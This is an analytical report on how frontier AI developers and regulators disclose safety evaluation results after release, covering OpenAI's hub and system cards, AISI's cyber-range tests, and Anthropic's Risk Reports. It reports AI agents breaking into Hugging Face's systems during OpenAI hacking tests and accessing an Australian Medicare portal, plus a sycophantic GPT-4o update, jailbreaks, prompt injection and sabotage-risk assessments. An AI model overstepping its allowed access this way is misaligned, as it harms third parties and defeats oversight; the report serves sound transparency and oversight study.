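# Disclosure of frontier AI evaluation results after release, and whether periodic reporting lasts

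## What is disclosed about a frontier model, and what makes a report periodic?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer one to customers, they test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests are called evaluations. Much of what outsiders learn from them comes from the system card, or model card, a document the developer publishes with the model. The model then stays in use, often for months, while the company and outside testers continue to test it. What others learn of these later results depends on who ran the tests and what they have promised or are required to disclose.

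Some evaluations measure capability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Other evaluations measure safeguards against harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model lies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. One of the twelve, the policy of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, set numerical limits for safeguards and conduct. To be fit for deployment, an xAI model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

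### Triggers and readers

A release, a date or an event can trigger a safety report. *California SB 53* (2025) includes all three triggers. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card that contains the required information also qualifies. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

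Only the quarterly summary is periodic. It is due every three months, whether or not the company has released anything, so it covers what the other triggers miss. Release rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only in-house, and incident reports come only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. A fixed schedule also lets outsiders see when a report is late. They can't infer anything from the absence of a new system card if no new model has appeared, but they know a quarterly summary is overdue if it is still missing in the fifth month.

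Reporting schedules are often flexible. California lets a developer substitute "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the state in writing. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, signatories should update the safety document on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, so the updates depend partly on changes to the model as well as on the date.

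Periodic testing differs from periodic reporting. At the end of 2025, METR found that Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter and that Microsoft planned a first-pass assessment at least every six months. Either company could keep to its schedule without publishing anything. A report is periodic when the company has promised to share it with someone at regular intervals. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report, its recurring assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months.

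A developer may disclose results to the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator. Anyone can read a transparency report on a developer's website, except for parts redacted to protect trade secrets, security and the like. A regulator may receive a report in confidence. California exempts the quarterly summaries from its public-records act, so a citizen cannot obtain them by request. An outside evaluator may see material under an agreement with the developer, as METR did when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Such evaluators are usually called "contracted", though they are not necessarily paid. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text in which developers meter use.

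More reporting therefore does not have to mean more publication, and some proposals separate the two. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose sending details of training runs and planned applications only to governments. Risk assessments from before and after deployment would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports, but not to the general public.

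### Why a release-day result goes stale

The European Commission's code lists reasons to update a safety document between its six-monthly dates, including further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, incidents and near misses, and better evaluation methods. Any of these can make a true statement about a model false, even if no one retracts it.

The simplest case is a change to the model itself. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. They continue training after the first tests, so one product name may cover several versions with different abilities.

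People get better at using a model even if the model itself doesn't change. Testers use the term elicitation for the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. OpenAI's safety policy, which METR quotes, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The computing budget alone can make a large difference. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the institute allows models 2.5 million tokens for each of its narrower hacking tasks so that old and new models remain comparable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its usual measure. On longer tasks it allows 100 million tokens, and it expects that performance would still improve with more.

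Safeguards can change even when a model's capabilities don't. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model, and attackers keep looking for ways around the safeguards in place. METR points out that refusal training may conceal a harmful ability at release that later comes out through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. A release-day safeguard score therefore measures resistance to the attacks that the testers knew and tried. Companies expect to make repairs, and Amazon's policy, for example, provides for fixing jailbreaks after deployment. Repair is no longer possible once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because, as AISI notes, users can then remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them.

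Errors in the tests also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and had to adjust some of them first. One was ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software vulnerabilities. Its creators estimated that only 60–70% of these allow the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This adjustment raises a raw score of 52% to 80% without any change in the model.

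These causes can make an old result wrong in either direction. Better elicitation makes an old capability score look too low, while a new filter can make an old warning look too severe. The reader cannot tell which way an old result is wrong without a newer one.

### Three of ten, then six of ten

One case shows how much a second report can matter. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. AISI had tested the model before deployment and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

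The hardest tests were two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding much from this, since the model got stuck in the ordinary office-IT sections.

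In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

Someone who read only the April report would have believed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network about one time in three, and that it could not yet complete the second range. They would also have had reason to rank it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts too. People made that comparison publicly, and Epoch AI attributes part of the resulting argument to there being two versions of Mythos Preview: an early internal checkpoint, which some of the first benchmark runs used, and the stronger version that Glasswing participants received on 7 April. AISI wrote only that it gained access to a newer checkpoint after its first report. If Epoch AI is right about which checkpoint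 that was, AISI's first result was already out of date when published, because it described a weaker model than the one customers had.

Ten attempts can prove that something is possible, but they are poor at measuring how often it happens. Three complete takeovers show that the model can do it under these conditions, and later failures wouldn't change that. If each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed chance of success, three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Six in ten are compatible with about 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives p ≈ 0.37).

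The doubling from three to six is, on its own, weak evidence that the model had improved. The completions of "Cooling Tower" also don't prove that the earlier checkpoint couldn't complete it, since even ten straight failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 31%. Results from many benchmarks are better evidence. When Epoch AI combined them, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while the earlier one was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), very close to GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint was probably stronger, and the agreement among several different tests supports this much more than the headline numbers do.

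These intervals account only for chance variation across ten attempts at the same network. More attempts at it would have narrowed them without showing how the model would do on other networks. Both cyber ranges also lacked active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI did not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Four checks of persistence

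A second report was worth having in this case, and later reports would be for the same reason. Below, "persistence" means that a series of reports continues in a form readers can use. It depends on whether each report is on time, covers the same models and risks as the one before, uses comparable measures, and includes results unfavourable to its publisher.

AISI's two reports on Mythos Preview show how the checks work and where they are hard to apply. Neither report had a due date. The first followed the announcement of a model, and in the second AISI promised further updates only "as the evidence develops". Reports issued this way can be valuable, but they are not periodic. The two reports do well on coverage, since both include the same model and both ranges. They do fairly well on measures. Both used ten attempts and the same maximum budget for "The Last Ones", but for "Cooling Tower"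 AISI gave the number of completed attacks and no average number of steps, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out of its index.

The check on unfavourable results is the hardest to apply, because an outsider cannot see what a publisher left out. It also depends on the publisher, since a hacking score that embarrasses a developer does little harm to a government institute. Outsiders can check a company's own reports only indirectly, by looking at whether the series has ever contained a finding that hurt the company, and whether outside reviewers or later disclosures have revealed something that an earlier report should have included.

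A series can fail a check without having ended. It ends when the publisher withdraws the commitment, or when the body that produced the reports closes or drops the work. If a date has passed without a report, that report is overdue, and a series with several overdue reports is irregular. A series can also stay on schedule but drop a risk or a class of models, which a reader who counts only publication dates will miss. The hardest case is a series that becomes confidential, because to the public it looks the same as one that has stopped, while a regulator may still be receiving every report on schedule and could run all four checks. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the series, such as a legal duty that remains in force or a recipient who confirms that the reports still arrive.

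## Do OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI report again after release?

Of these four companies, OpenAI came closest to promising a periodic report. On 14 May 2025 it opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page showing how several of its models scored on the same safety tests. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) that system cards describe safety at launch, whereas the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis". It promised to update the page "periodically" but named no interval.

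### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI made this promise after weeks of criticism. The Financial Times had reported that some of its safety testers now got only days with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). NBC Miami connected the hub with a CNBC report in which industry experts accused AI leaders of putting products ahead of research. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, noted that OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, only weeks earlier because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them when it should not have. OpenAI presented the hub as part of a company-wide effort to communicate "more proactively" about safety.

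The results came in four groups. One covered disallowed content, meaning requests that a model should refuse under OpenAI's policies, such as requests for hateful material. An automated grader checked whether the model avoided unsafe answers and whether it still complied with harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would never give an unsafe answer. Another group covered jailbreaks, using prompts collected from human testers and an academic benchmark called StrongReject. On StrongReject, OpenAI measured how safe a model stayed against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. This is stricter than averaging over all techniques, and more realistic because an attacker can pick whatever works.

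The tests for hallucinations, or factual errors, were SimpleQA (4,000 short factual questions) and PersonQA (questions about people). The models had to answer without searching the web, so they would probably have scored higher with search. The remaining tests covered the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the messages a model receives by authority. When instructions conflicted, the model had to follow the system message over the application developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

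None of the four groups measured sycophancy, so the hub would not have shown that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic. The groups also left out the dangerous capabilities that most concern governments. In February, in an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had described a separate scorecard for those, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion and autonomy. For a fuller view of a model, OpenAI referred the hub's readers to its system cards and to assessments under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Even if OpenAI had updated the hub every month, it would still have published the results most relevant to catastrophic risk with new releases.

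Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* raised a different objection, that OpenAI ran the tests and chose which results to show, so nothing guaranteed that it would share all its concerns. OpenAI acknowledged the selection, calling the contents a "subset" of its tests and a "snapshot". The objection also applies to system cards, but it is more serious for a results page that is meant to continue, because the company can drop a test when the scores turn bad. Readers need to know why a test was removed.

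### How long OpenAI kept the hub up to date

At launch, the hub covered models including GPT-4.1 through GPT-4.5, according to Engadget. A surviving copy of the launch text is dated 14 May 2025. OpenAI appears to have updated the page since then, because an undated tutorial called *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, which was online by February 2026, describes tests that the launch text lacks. One of them, Production Benchmarks, is a set of difficult, many-turn conversations. Another checks whether a model playing a maths tutor can be tricked into giving away the answer.

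OpenAI had introduced the Production Benchmarks with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. If the tutorial describes the hub accurately, OpenAI revised it at least once between then and February 2026. It is unclear how many times OpenAI revised the hub or when it last did so.

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, so the test no longer revealed small changes. OpenAI had already warned of this problem, called saturation, when it launched the hub. It now planned to stop publishing the test's results. A page that compares models on fixed tests stops being useful once every model passes, but results from new tests cannot be compared with earlier ones unless the company also runs the new tests on its old models.

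By May 2026 OpenAI's main safety page linked to a "deployment safety hub" and to individual system cards, but did not mention the Safety Evaluations Hub. This was true of the versions saved on 24 and 28 May, and again in August and September, by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages. The page's list of system cards was also out of date. On 5 September its newest entry was GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February, although OpenAI had since published cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

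The introduction to OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the site behind that link, resembles the old promise. In it, OpenAI offers to share how deployed models perform in evaluations and the steps it takes "to improve over time". In November 2026, however, every item listed there as an update was a system card, a model card, an addendum to one or a notice about a changed model. The site index OpenAI published in June is also organized by card, with a set of pages for each card, including one for each section.

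The new hub has replaced the old one on OpenAI's website but doesn't serve the same purpose. It is a library of documents about releases, so a reader who wants to follow one test across several models has to open several cards. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to decide, because a promise to update "periodically" sets no deadline. Wiggers reported a more definite intention, to update the hub with "major model updates", and OpenAI released several major models after February 2026. At most, the evidence supports saying that the commitment lapsed quietly. OpenAI could answer that it moved the same information into its cards, and to a considerable extent it did.

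### What OpenAI adds after launch

OpenAI often tests its older models again when it launches a new one. Its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, gives results for four generations on requests for help with violent crime. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.921, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.959, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.925 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.934, where higher is better. OpenAI reran the tests on the latest versions of the older models and warned that the values might differ slightly from those it had published at launch. The card alone therefore shows that the score fell after GPT-5.2 Instant and then only partly recovered.

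OpenAI also publishes new results when it changes a model without changing its name. An early case is the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the version of GPT-5 Instant from 15 August 2025 with the one that replaced it on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the change and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. The addendum also shows a slightly worse hallucination rate.

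OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is more thorough. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, into ChatGPT, but kept the July versions in its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product. Each name therefore referred to two different models. The card labels them by month and states which products use which, so readers can tell what the results apply to. OpenAI also reported that the August version of Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. It said it had seen no such increase in bad responses during trials with real users and would investigate the difference.

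That finding matters for the fourth check of persistence, whether a series includes results that hurt its publisher. ChatGPT's handling of self-harm is one of OpenAI's most sensitive subjects, and the company published the decline on the day it replaced the model. It still released the replacement, and outsiders cannot check the trials it relied on.

OpenAI publishes corrections in change logs. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. By the end of the month it had logged changes to the card on three dates. On 9 September it added a caution to the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) that not having observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health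 advice, which it had run with the wrong configuration, and added results from revised alignment tests. On 29 September it added an appendix on a product built on the model.

The log makes the card much more useful than an undated web page that changes without notice, but the entry on HealthBench gives neither the old scores nor the size of the error. Only someone who had kept the original card could tell whether the correction raised or lowered the model's scores.

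The measures also change quickly. In the August card, OpenAI scored the Production Benchmarks by the share of outputs that its policies did not disallow. Four weeks later, in the Astra card, it used a "safe completion rate" that covers the model's actions as well as its words. It also dropped two older tests that had been in the August card, because recent models had saturated them. Both tested for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. In both cards, OpenAI warned readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier cards. These changes are defensible as measurement, but they mean that readers depend on OpenAI to rerun old models on new tests, and OpenAI decides which old models to include.

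OpenAI has not treated every model this way. It released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card that covered only Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on an online forum, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, including biological research and organising cyberattacks. As far as its authors knew, OpenAI had run no safety evaluations on Pro. The post traced the practice back at least to an earlier model, o3-pro.

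A missing card does not prove that no one ran the tests, and a Pro model may have much in common with the version that has a card. But a model can do considerably more with a larger computing budget, so readers need measurements to know how similar the two are. OpenAI did better in one respect with the next generation. It published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and, as ConductAtlas recorded, updated it a day later with information on the safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro when developers use them through its API.

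OpenAI does report again after release, and fairly often. Its new hub also lists updates to GPT-6 models in October 2026, one of them dated the 29th. OpenAI nearly always reports because a model is new or has changed, and occasionally because someone found an error. The reports can look like a monthly series while the company releases something every month, but they would stop if the releases did.

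### Google, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know less about what these three companies disclose after release, and their record in 2025 was poor even at release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It said the delay was because the first version was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, written when the hub opened, described a wider pattern of companies publishing safety reports months late or not at all. It also reported that a recent Gemini model had done worse on safety tests than its predecessors, and that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety report.

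xAI's breach of trust was more serious than Google's. xAI set a date and missed it, which clearly broke a promise. Google's delay broke with the usual practice of publishing a model card alongside a model, and the dispute was over whether an experimental release counts. The experimental label is a weak excuse, though, because a company could use it to avoid publishing many cards for models the public is already using.

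METR found that the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta state how often each company will evaluate its models, but that xAI's does not. This finding is about testing models, not publishing the results.

The content of the cards has improved. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of nine AI providers, found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare one version of a model with another. In its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google reports how refusals and safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro. Meta compares Llama 4 with Llama 3.3 on cyberattacks, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. xAI used its card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Of these cards, only Google's dates from 2026, so the survey is better evidence of what Meta and xAI had reported by 2025 than of how they report on their newest models.

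A comparison with an older model is a kind of later report, but a limited one, because it appears when the company releases a new model and usually covers just the immediate predecessor. xAI waited until the next model's card to correct its mistaken figure, so anyone who relied on that figure had to read the new card to learn that it was wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, corrected the Astra card itself.

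*Silent Updates* also finds that none of the nine providers has a public mechanism that ties a published result to the exact version customers are using. Google's cloud service, for instance, offers names that automatically point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. A business that uses such a name may get a different model without changing anything, and the card it read last month may describe the old one. OpenAI's labels for July and August partly solve this problem, but readers must trust that the company applied them correctly.

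| Company | Card at release | Later results | Stated commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same day for GPT-6 Astra (2026); GPT-5.4 Pro not covered (2026) | Change logs, addenda, cards for changed models, new scores for older models | Hub updates "periodically", with no interval |
| Google | About three weeks after first access for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Gemini 3 Pro compared with its successor in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card (2026) | A frequency for testing |
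| Meta | Card with safety tests for Llama 4 (2025) | Llama 3.3 compared with its successor in the Llama 4 card (2025) | A frequency for testing |
| xAI | About six weeks after launch for Grok 4 (2025) | Earlier error corrected in the Grok 4.1 card (2025) | No frequency for testing; missed its deadline for a promised safety report (2025) |

Outside organisations have obtained some further information from the companies. Google, OpenAI and Meta each submitted a report on a flagship model that was already on the market for the December 2025 transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), according to *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). CRFM's team had to prepare the report on xAI's Grok 3 itself. CRFM set the timetable, and the exercise shows that three of the four companies will take part when asked.

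Other outside reviews suggest that publishing more cards would not be enough. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven firms, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. One of its reviewers complained that the firms usually did not explain how a test related to the risk it was supposed to measure.

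A year later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that all four companies had published or updated fuller safety policies as legal deadlines approached. It judged that the policies had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The index gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was harsher, concluding from the same index that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

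The index grades a company's safety work as a whole, so xAI's fall does not show that it reported less after release. The complaint about thresholds is more relevant, because if a company has never stated what score would be unacceptable, a later report can show that the score has changed but not whether the company should act on the change.

### Reports after an incident

Incidents can force companies to disclose information that they would not have published with a model release or on a regular schedule. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

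OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, one day after that discovery and ten days after the attack began. It promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". On 29 July it added that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research were to assess the agents' behaviour. OpenAI kept its promise of a technical report, publishing it on 26 August, 36 days after the first account. METR and Redwood, which OpenAI had invited and which could contradict it, published their findings the same day.

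In the report, OpenAI stressed that the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products. The agents had been running without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI applies to models in public use. This is a fair point about the risk to customers, but release-day reporting leaves out models like the one mainly responsible, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The prototype would not have had a system card, and without the break-in the public would probably never have heard of it.

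The incident later led to changes in a system card as well. OpenAI's 9 September revisions to the Astra card included an explanation of how one alignment test, a honeypot that gives the model a staged opportunity to misbehave, related to the model's training and to the events at Hugging Face. The explanation matters because a model trained on lessons from an incident may do well on a similar test without having become more trustworthy in general.

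OpenAI took much longer to report another incident, which involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. That was 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on when in August it found out. It had told the public about the Hugging Face attack one day after tracing the attack to its own agents.

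The two cases differ in ways that may excuse part of the gap. Hugging Face had already made the attack public when OpenAI identified its agents as the cause, so silence would have achieved little and might have looked like concealment. A company that discovers an old incident in its own records has to work out what happened and whom to tell, with less outside pressure to hurry. Outside pressure is a poor substitute for a deadline because it is weakest when only the company knows that something has gone wrong. Even a strict deadline that ran from discovery would not have shortened the first six weeks of the Medicare delay. That would have required closer monitoring of the agents or regular reviews of their past activity.

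## Has Anthropic kept its schedule of Risk Reports?

Anthropic has kept to its schedule so far, but it has faced only one deadline. On 24 February 2026, it published its first Risk Report and promised a new one every three to six months. It published the second on 14 August, ten days before the deadline. No third report appears to have come out by December 2026, but the deadline for it is 14 February 2027.

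One interval is little evidence of whether Anthropic keeps to its schedule, so it also helps to know how the company treated earlier deadlines and how easily it could change this one.

### From a testing interval to a reporting promise

The schedule is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, set a schedule for testing but not for publication. It required Anthropic to repeat its full evaluations after a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after three months of improvements to an existing model.

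Anthropic missed the three-month interval within a year or so. In an October 2024 entry on the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished its most recent evaluations three days late, and says the delay allowed better elicitation. Version 2.0 of the policy, issued the same day, doubled the interval to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that the three-month interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

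The three-day delay was harmless, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. The longer interval may well have produced better tests. But Anthropic responded to missing the deadline by moving it, which shows the weakness of deadlines that companies set for themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the six-month interval as a trigger for testing. In a footnote on its assessments of hacking ability, Anthropic also said it hoped to publish updates about every six months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company promised, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Version 3.4 has the same sentence. Unlike the updates under the European code, these reports are due even if no model has changed.

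Anthropic can easily amend this promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, so it could lengthen the interval to a year without advance notice, but not in secret. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026 and left the interval unchanged each time.

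### What a Risk Report has to contain

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the danger from all its covered models together, not one release at a time as in a system card. It must describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and behavior, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

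Each report must also describe notable cases in which Anthropic's safeguards departed from what the previous report described, and review decisions made between reports to use new models internally. Readers can then compare each report with the last, which is hard to do with system cards.

The look-back also covers the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals introduced in version 3.0. Anthropic (2026), announcing that version, calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but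 the record preserves the original wording and target date, so readers can check whether the company lowered the target before declaring success.

In July, Anthropic loosened the rules on which models a report must cover. Version 3.0 required a report to cover every model in public use on the day of publication, and any internal model that could pose significant extra risk. Since version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a report only has to describe the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic argued that it could be more thorough if it did not have to add very recent developments at short notice.

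Because of the change, the August report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, a new model. Anthropic released it after the report's coverage date of 15 July but before the report was published exactly 30 days later. A model released the day after a coverage date can now go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report.

Anthropic may redact material for reasons that include legal requirements, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason, which Anthropic says it had already done in February. The same version reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material, which are plausible reasons.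 But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted report.

### When outsiders must review a report

External review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that an outside reader could not judge its conclusions. Under the July definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in pace, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that definition.

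When both conditions hold, Anthropic must give a reviewer the report with almost no redactions and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review of any report, or part of one, regardless of those conditions, though the review may be private. Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where previously it only had to consult the Trust, and must brief it regularly. The Trust did not request a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, urged it to request one next time.

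### The reports so far

Anthropic published precursors to its Risk Reports before it adopted the schedule. It calls its Safeguards Report of May 2025 a "proto-Risk Report". In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the models deployed that summer might act against their developers' intentions in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed the work. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote these documents to answer particular questions or accompany particular models, and began publishing reports on a schedule two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report.

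| | First Risk Report | Second Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 February 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Gap since previous Risk Report | None (first in the series) | 171 days |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2", with other models in use on 15 July |
| Misalignment risk | Very low | Low |
| Outside review | METR on automated research, 8 May | METR on misalignment, 20 October; METR on automated research, 5 November |
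| Reviewer's main finding on automated research | Report did not adequately support its "very low" rating | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The 186-page second report discloses information that no system card would have, including the existence of Model 2. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the model is more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's researchers use it heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic has no plans to release it.

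Another is a serious failure of safeguards. Anthropic runs automatic filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not work on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this the most serious matter in the report, although most coverage led with the misalignment rating.

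The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that a setting intended only for employees had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the company's monitoring did not cover the traffic. About 50,000 contractors had used the platforms. When Anthropic searched the conversations, it flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from its own teams, and found no clear malicious use. It acknowledged that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

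The filters were still off when Anthropic published its February report, in which it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic corrected this in its second report. That correction is the best argument so far for a series of reports, since a one-time report would have left the omission uncorrected.

### How the series does on the four checks

The August report was on time. It covered the same broad dangers as the first report and added places where they might arise. Because of the new coverage date, however, it did not have to include the latest public model.

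Anthropic changed two of the thresholds between the reports, which makes the measures harder to compare. In February the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons potentially far more damaging than past catastrophes. Since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. The new threshold is higher in that respect, because a model could help significantly without replacing an expert.

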